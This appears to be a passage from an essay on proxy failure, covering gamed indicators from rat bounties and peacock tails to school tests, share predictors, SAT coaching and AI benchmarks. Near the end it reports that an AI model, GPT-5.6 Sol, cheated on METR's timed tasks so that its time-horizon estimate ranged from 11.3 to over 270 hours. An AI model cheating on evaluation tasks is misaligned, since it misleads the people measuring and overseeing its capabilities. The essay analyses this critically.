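Choosing at random between indicators is more promising. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, an hour of studying added 2 marks each to the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating or copying added 3 to only one of them. If the teacher tosses a coin at the end of term to decide which mark becomes the grade, an hour of studying raises the grade by 2 and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 1.5 on average. Giving the two marks equal weight has the same effect, but with the coin the teacher has to mark only one piece of work, just as an exam can test a few topics from a long syllabus. However, a student who did better on the other piece gets a lower grade than they deserve. Manheim warns that people may see randomness as unfair for this reason.

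The support for randomisation is mainly theoretical and differs between models. Frankel and Kartik cite work on other problems in which random decisions or deliberately noisy tests improve accuracy.

Choosing the criteria after people have acted has a similar advantage, because nobody can aim at a formula that doesn't exist yet. An evaluator who notices gaming can also disregard the numbers it affected. But this discretion also lets an evaluator pick criteria that favour a friend or justify a decision already made, and people have to wait longer for feedback. Manheim suggests letting the evaluator choose only among measures or weights announced beforehand, or giving the choice to an outsider.

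Frankel and Kartik's model suggests another drawback of deciding later, which Manheim doesn't discuss. A college that decides how much to rely on marks after seeing them will make the best use of them. Applicants who foresee this will behave as they would at the fixed point, so the college loses the benefit of committing to rely on marks less. Deciding later therefore helps if it leaves people unsure what to fake, but makes things worse if they can guess what the evaluator will do.

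### Adding and dropping indicators

Adding indicators guards against tricks that move only one of them, and it can also protect what the existing ones leave out. Manheim gives the example of a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic, so science, art and physical education have a weight of zero. Even a crude measure of time spent on art would reduce the pressure to drop it. But extra tests take up teaching time.

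People can also game each new indicator. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a later survey, to seem poorer. It also cites research showing that extra indicators of poverty can make welfare programmes less accurate where officials are corruptible, because more indicators make it harder to check who is eligible. A longer list of criteria is therefore not necessarily safer, and the public may find it harder to hold anyone to it.

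The opposite response is to drop any indicator that people can manipulate. *Strategic Feature Selection* notes that policymakers often do this, although researchers don't fully understand when it improves predictions. In the scholarship model, dropping the test never improves them. The best amount of reliance on the test shrinks as the test becomes easier to manipulate, but it doesn't reach zero, because relying on the test a little causes almost no loss from gaming. This agrees with Holmstrom's conclusion that any informative signal is worth using a little. Dropping an indicator can still make sense if collecting it is expensive, or if applicants would waste a lot of money on gaming it.

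### Checking the records, and checking the property

An audit can raise the cost of lying. Suppose a household would gain £100 by hiding its television, and inspectors visit one household in twenty. If they catch a lie, the household loses the £100 and pays a fine. The fine has to be more than £1,900 for lying to lose money on average. More frequent inspections would allow a smaller fine, but they cost money and intrude on honest households as well.

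Auditing records catches only false records. Participants in Nairobi who sent extra texts to seem richer did send them, so an auditor would have found nothing wrong. To catch this kind of gaming, someone has to check the property the indicator is meant to track. Manheim gives the example of a company that rewards its staff for sales. The company can watch for fewer repeat purchases or less satisfied customers, which may be later signs of overzealous selling.

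In the scholarship model, marks are most informative when nothing depends on them, so the college could check for gaming by giving a random sample of its new students a second test with no consequences. This would cost less than retesting everyone. If the gap between the two marks varied a lot from student to student, the college would know that gaming was distorting its awards. The students would, however, need some other reason to take the second test seriously.

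The second test stays useful only while nobody attaches consequences to it, and people are often tempted to. Manheim describes a phonics check for young children in British schools, which its developers validated as a way to find pupils at risk of falling behind in reading. It soon became a way to judge teachers and schools.

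## How long indicators have lasted

An indicator under pressure may stop tracking its property within weeks or keep working for decades. How long it lasts depends mainly on how fast those who respond to it learn, how often they find out whether an attempt has worked, and how hard it is to find a way to move the indicator without changing the property. It also depends on whether the people who rely on the indicator notice when it stops tracking the property and repair it.

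Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds a trick that raises exam marks without any learning. At a school where 100 students take one exam a year, someone should find the trick after about a century. If half a million students take the exam, about 50 of them will find it the first time the exam is held. A computer program that makes 10,000 attempts an hour should find it in about an hour.

The trick then has to spread. A student can tell a friend the same day, whereas a stag able to pull its larynx down unusually far could pass this on only to its offspring. Tricks that take more effort or money spread more slowly because fewer people find them worth using. If a trick for one exam paper takes two years to spread but the examiners write a new paper every year, the exam may remain a useful indicator indefinitely, although no single paper would.

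### A theory of proxy failure

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. Deliveries grew exponentially over the following months, but there seemed to be as many rats as ever. The heaps of bodies became a nuisance, so the officials began paying for tails instead. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some people started breeding rats. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats and the population surged.

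*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce a general theory of "proxy failure". In this theory, a "regulator" pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy. The regulator can be a government, a market or a population of peahens, and the agents can be rat catchers, peacocks or competing habits in one person's brain. Addictive drugs, for example, act directly on dopamine, which the brain uses as a proxy for value, so drug-taking comes to seem more valuable than it is.

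According to the theory, pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that many causes of the proxy are partly independent of the goal. The second condition is close to step 2. The theory adds a reason to expect agents to raise the proxy in ways unrelated to the goal, since raising the proxy alone often seems to take less effort than raising both. John and colleagues also expect more complex systems to offer more ways to do this, though they say that nobody has yet tested this rigorously.

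Pressure on an indicator doesn't guarantee that it will fail, and one of the constraints that John and colleagues discuss is pressure on the regulator itself. A company might pay its sales staff by the number of phone calls they make. If the staff then keep their calls short and sales fall, the managers have to change the scheme or risk bankruptcy. A Soviet factory faced no such risk. In a story they call apocryphal, planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced millions of flimsy ones. When the planners rewarded weight instead, it made a single enormous nail.

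Competition of this kind limits how long people keep using a bad indicator, which is a different question from how long a good one stays good. Without competition, bad indicators can last a very long time. *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* (Fernández-Dols, 2024), a commentary on the theory, gives the example of religious ritual. Mafiosi in films respect Catholic rites without becoming holy, yet churches that treat such rites as a path to holiness have lasted for thousands of years. So long use is weak evidence that an indicator works, unless its users would have suffered if it didn't.

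Decoupling can also stop before it is complete. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) simulated people competing on a proxy and found that corruption settled at a level that depended on how much information the proxy captured and how much the competitors cared about the goal for its own sake. Models like this one and the one of the college choosing how far to rely on test marks show where the process ends. They are less useful for predicting when it ends, because equilibrium analysis assumes that the world has stopped changing. John and colleagues suspect that many real systems never reach equilibrium.

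### The proxy treadmill

If a regulator notices that an indicator is failing, it can demand a higher reading or add a second indicator. The agents then look for ways to raise the new reading, and the regulator has to respond again. John and colleagues call this the *proxy treadmill*, a term they take from the biologists McCoy and Haig. They expect it to make signals unstable and more elaborate, and to push readings ever higher.

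Their main example comes from pregnancy. In the ancestors of humans and some other mammals, mothers appear to have used luteinizing hormone in early pregnancy as a sign that an embryo was healthy. Embryos evolved chorionic gonadotropin, a hormone that mimics it. Mothers came to require more, embryos produced more, and mutations made the hormone last longer in the mother's blood. Embryos now make amounts that one researcher called "heroic". Biologists have reconstructed this sequence from traces in the genomes of primates and horses, so it is less certain than an observed failure. If it is right, each round took many generations, because a suitable mutation had to arise and spread.

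In human institutions, a round can last as long as it takes to revise a rule. Moldoveanu (2024), in *Regulator and agent sophistication as an explanation-generating engine for proxy failure dynamics*, describes a saleswoman who earns 10% commission on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. If she sells $4 million spread evenly over a year, she earns $400,000. If she delays or hurries her deals so that they all close in one quarter, she earns $650,000 for the same sales.

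The salesperson's employer can fix this by paying a flat percentage. But the company hired her because she understands selling better than her managers do, and Moldoveanu argues that she can almost always find another way to game the scheme. Companies can hire former salespeople to supervise the current ones, though he thinks a clever enough salesperson could outwit them too.

Sometimes a regulator sees the problem but can't solve it alone. Princeton University tried on its own to stop grade inflation. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. Like a college that relies less on test marks while its rivals don't, Princeton was put at a disadvantage by its own restraint and didn't get the benefits of others showing the same restraint.

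The treadmill conflicts most with theories in which costly signals stay reliable indefinitely. Harris (2024), in *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, traces the disagreement to assumptions about three rates: how fast observers change their preference for a signal, how fast signallers increase their investment in it, and how fast the cost of producing it falls. In models of the handicap principle, the cost is fixed and observers can quickly learn to ignore an inflated signal, so reliable signals persist. If the cost falls faster than investment rises, even costly signals eventually inflate. If observers are slow to change their preference, inflated signals stay in use longer.

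Harris offers this as a way to compare models and hasn't yet developed it into a full model, but we can apply it to Spence's certificate, which brings a reward of 10 and costs able workers 1 per level and the others 2. If coaching cuts the others' cost per level by 0.1 a year, an employer who always requires level 6 can separate the two groups for a little over three years, until the others find it worthwhile too. Raising the requirement as the others' cost falls keeps the groups apart for almost ten years, though by the ninth year the able workers spend nearly all of their reward on meeting it.

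Browning and Veit (2024), in *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure*, doubt that adding indicators has to lead to an endless cycle. Researchers in their field long judged animals' welfare by signs of stress, such as hormone levels in the blood. This encouraged people to reduce stress and overlook whether animals had any good experiences. Browning and Veit expect that a few well-chosen indicators of different aspects of welfare would be stable, because together they would be causally linked to welfare. This is plausible where gaming each indicator takes a different trick, as with the test and the homework in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example. But it is still a prediction, since they don't report a set of indicators that has held up.

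### Failures that may not be failures

Two of the biological examples are open to dispute. John and colleagues suggest that peahens who choose males with large tails can end up with less healthy offspring, because a preference for large tails can sustain itself once it is common. Nonacs (2024), in *The cost of success or failure for proxy signals in ecological problems*, replies that a peahen's evolutionary success depends on how many grandchildren she has. If other peahens like large tails, a son with a large tail will father more chicks than a healthy son with a small one. On this view the tail has always been an accurate indicator of how many grandchildren a peahen will have. Nonacs is right that the answer depends on what the tail is supposed to indicate, and nobody can say when an indicator failed without first specifying that.

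His second objection is weaker. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats. One researcher saw 18 newborn opossums reach the pouch and compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues argue that newborns have therefore evolved very strong forearms at the expense of the rest of their bodies, so a less healthy infant with strong arms can beat a healthier one. Nonacs answers that a newborn gains nothing by reaching a teat if it then dies before breeding, so it should balance arms against body just as its mother would want.

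But a newborn is competing with its siblings. Suppose one infant would have a 50% chance of surviving to breed if it got the last teat, and its sibling would have a 60% chance. The mother does better if the sibling gets the teat, but the first infant does better by taking it, even allowing for their shared genes, because it will die otherwise. So the race can favour infants that their mother would not have chosen, though this example doesn't show how often that happens.

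Nonacs suggests warning colours as a better example. Many harmless animals have evolved the bright colours of poisonous ones, yet predators rarely stop avoiding animals with these colours. If attacking a poisonous animal harms a predator as much as 19 meals would benefit it, the predator should avoid the colours as long as more than one in 20 of the animals that have them is poisonous. An indicator can therefore remain useful despite a great deal of cheating if ignoring it is dangerous enough, even when the same amount of cheating would ruin an indicator that was safer to ignore.

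People also use indicators in their own thinking. In *availability*, a mental shortcut, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This can mislead them, for instance when heavy news coverage makes a rare event seem common. Burns (2024) points out in *Proxies, heuristics, and goal alignment* that such shortcuts fit John and colleagues' description of a proxy but don't seem to get worse with use. A person's memory has no aims that conflict with the person's own, so nothing inside the person learns to exploit the shortcut. Burns concludes that the remedy for a failing proxy may be to bring people's aims closer together instead of looking for a better proxy.

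Part of the explanation may simply be that, as Burns notes, people would probably have stopped using a shortcut that got worse with use, so the ones psychologists study are the survivors. Agreement about aims protects an indicator only from gaming by the people who agree. An advertiser with different aims can still exploit the availability shortcut by repeating a brand name until it comes easily to mind.

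### Four cases with dates

The theory predicts that indicators lose their usefulness sooner when learning is faster and feedback is more frequent. Testing this requires cases in which someone recorded both the dates and the size of the loss. The four cases below come from education, finance and AI.

| Indicator | Pressure | Time | Size of the loss | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky's reading test | Rewards and penalties for schools | 2 years | Almost none of the gain appeared elsewhere | A national test |
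| 97 predictors of share returns | Investors trading on published research | Varies, counted from publication | 58% of the original return, partly luck | Later returns |
| SWE-bench Verified | Competition between AI developers | 18 months | Unknown | An audit by OpenAI |
| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Rewards for completing tasks | None | 11.3 hours or more than 270 | Rescoring the cheating |

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a new state test and used the results to reward or penalise schools. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared the results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that had no consequences for Kentucky's schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough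 to take an average pupil past roughly 77% of the earlier group. Scores on the national test didn't rise. In mathematics both rose, but the gain on the state test was about four times as large.

The two tests didn't cover exactly the same material, so pupils could have learned some things that only the state test measured. But Kentucky had based its test partly on the national one, so this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The mathematics results suggest that the pupils did learn something, but much less than the state scores implied. The national tests were two years apart, so this comparison can't show whether the state scores had already become misleading in the first year.

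Share prices provide much more frequent feedback. Financial economists have published many characteristics of companies that seem to predict which shares will do well. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 of them. They compared the return from trading on each in three periods: the years the original researchers had studied, from the end of those years until publication, and after publication. Compared with the first period, the average return was 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third.

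So a predictor that had earned 10% a year in the original data would then earn 7.4% until publication and 4.2% after it. The first drop happened before most investors could have read the research, so it was probably due largely to luck in the original results, since researchers tend to publish the predictors that did best. The further drop of 3.2 points is McLean and Pontiff's estimate of the effect of publication. Returns fell less among shares that were risky or expensive to trade, as one would expect if investors were using the research but cost limited their trading.

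Investors caused this decoupling by changing the property itself, the future return, much as the company's windmills slow the wind. If cheap shares tend to do well, investors who learn this will buy them, and the price rises until there is less to gain. Nobody moved the indicator by an unrelated route, as a student does by cheating in an exam, and it still gives the same reading.

### A benchmark with two faults

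*SWE-bench Verified* is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. An AI model solves a problem if its changes to the code pass the problem's tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and developers used it to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using it and said it no longer measured coding ability well.

OpenAI gave two reasons. First, leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could pass by remembering a solution. Second, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

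Like the leaked exam questions, the leaked problems let a model get a better score without being better at programming. The faulty tests have the opposite effect. A model can write a correct solution and get no credit, so the property can improve without moving the indicator. Pressure and time didn't cause this fault, since the tests were just as faulty on the day of release, but it mattered little while models were failing most of the problems.

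Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for scientific publishing in *Proxy failures in practice*. They argue that publishers' profits were always a poor measure of performance, even before any feedback could corrupt the measure, because researchers write and review the papers without being paid by the publishers.

The benchmark's two faults also make each other worse. The audit's figure comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If the tests for those problems rejected every correct solution except the one they were written for, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model could score higher only by luck or by knowing what the tests expected, which it could have learned from seeing the original solutions. Above 84%, a higher score could then mean that the model remembers more of those solutions.

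The 18 months between release and retirement are therefore a poor estimate of how long the benchmark worked. The problems came from public projects, so some solutions may have been in training data from the start. OpenAI's audit doesn't show how many points models gained by remembering solutions, and the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the other 362 problems, which models failed less often. The audit was also a less independent check than Kentucky's, because OpenAI had released the benchmark and its own models competed on it.

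The last case had no reliable period. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

No way of scoring the cheated tasks solves the problem. Counting them as successes credits the model with an ability it didn't use. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have completed them honestly, which the cheating doesn't prove. Leaving them out is fair only if the model was no more likely to cheat on hard tasks than on easy ones. METR had also said in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures would have been doubtful even without cheating.

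### Admissions tests after decades of coaching

American students have taken the SAT, a college admissions test, since 1926. A place at a good college is valuable, and companies have sold coaching for the test for decades. The SAT still works as an indicator, so pressure and time alone are not enough to ruin one.

The standardized admissions test seems to have kept much of its value. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2024) cites a 2020 University of California report, which found that scores helped to predict how well students did across demographic groups and subjects, even among students with similar school grades. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology dropped its test requirement but restored it for the 2022–23 admissions cycle, arguing that scores helped it to find well-prepared students from poorer backgrounds whose schools didn't offer advanced courses. The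 Californian finding is stronger evidence, because MIT was defending its own policy.

One reason may be that coaching has little effect. Briggs (2009), in *Preparation for College Admission Exams*, reviewed the research and put the average gain at about 30 points on the mathematics and reading sections combined, which are scored from 400 to 1,600. If half of all applicants, chosen at random, gained 30 points from coaching, and scores otherwise had a standard deviation of 200, coaching would account for less than 1% of the variation in scores. Thirty points could still decide the outcome for an applicant near a cut-off, and some people gain far more than the average, but a college comparing thousands of applicants would hardly notice the difference.

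The test also has several features that should make an indicator last. Students can take it only a few times, and each attempt takes a morning. The examiners supervise them and keep writing new questions, so a student who memorises an old paper gains little. The examiners have also had to redesign the test several times since 1926, so it has lasted as a series of tests, each replacing the last.

The evidence is limited because colleges can't check how the students they didn't admit would have done. Scores could also predict results partly for the wrong reason. Parents who can pay for coaching can often pay for help at college too, so a coached score might predict good grades without measuring what the student knew at 17. This would matter to a college that wants to find ability wherever it is, but not to one that only wants to predict grades.

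Many colleges have nevertheless stopped requiring the tests. By 2019, a third of the more than 900 colleges that used the Common Application, a shared application form, did not require scores. In the 2021–22 season, after the pandemic began, 95% did not. The colleges mostly gave reasons other than the tests becoming less useful as an indicator, including the pandemic and a wish for more diverse students.

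Dessein and colleagues propose another reason for colleges to stop requiring test scores. A college may want to admit a good fencer with a low score, and the public may object if it can see that the college turned down someone with a higher one. If neither applicant has to submit a score, the public has less to object to. In this model, the college drops the requirement because the public can see the scores too, even though the test is as informative as ever.

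Making the test optional can also raise a different indicator, the average student score that some college rankings use. If four students have scores of 1,500, 1,400, 1,200 and 1,100, the average is 1,300. If the two with the lowest scores don't submit them, the average rises to 1,450, although the college has the same students. Dessein and colleagues cite a research review that concluded that optional testing had done little for diversity but may have helped colleges in the rankings.

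### Which cases people report

Averaging these cases wouldn't give a typical lifetime, because people rarely have a reason to write about an indicator that keeps working, while a dramatic failure may become famous. Suppose 1,000 indicators come under pressure and 50 of them, or 5%, fail within two years. If researchers write up 40 of the failures and only 10 of the 950 indicators that keep working, 80% of the published cases will be quick failures.

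Other failures are never discovered. Kentucky's reading scores would have looked like a great success without the national test, and few indicators have a second measure to check them against. So the published cases leave out some failures as well as some successes, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

The periods don't measure the same thing either. Kentucky's two years are the time between one check and the next, while SWE-bench Verified's 18 months run from its release to the day OpenAI stopped using it. Neither period begins when the pressure began or ends when the indicator stopped working.

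McLean and Pontiff came closest to avoiding these problems, because they collected many predictors and followed all of them, whether or not they later failed. Their average is therefore more informative than any single case. But it describes predictors that looked good enough to publish, in a market where thousands of professionals are paid to find and use them. A reading test or a deer's roar could remain useful for a much shorter or longer time.
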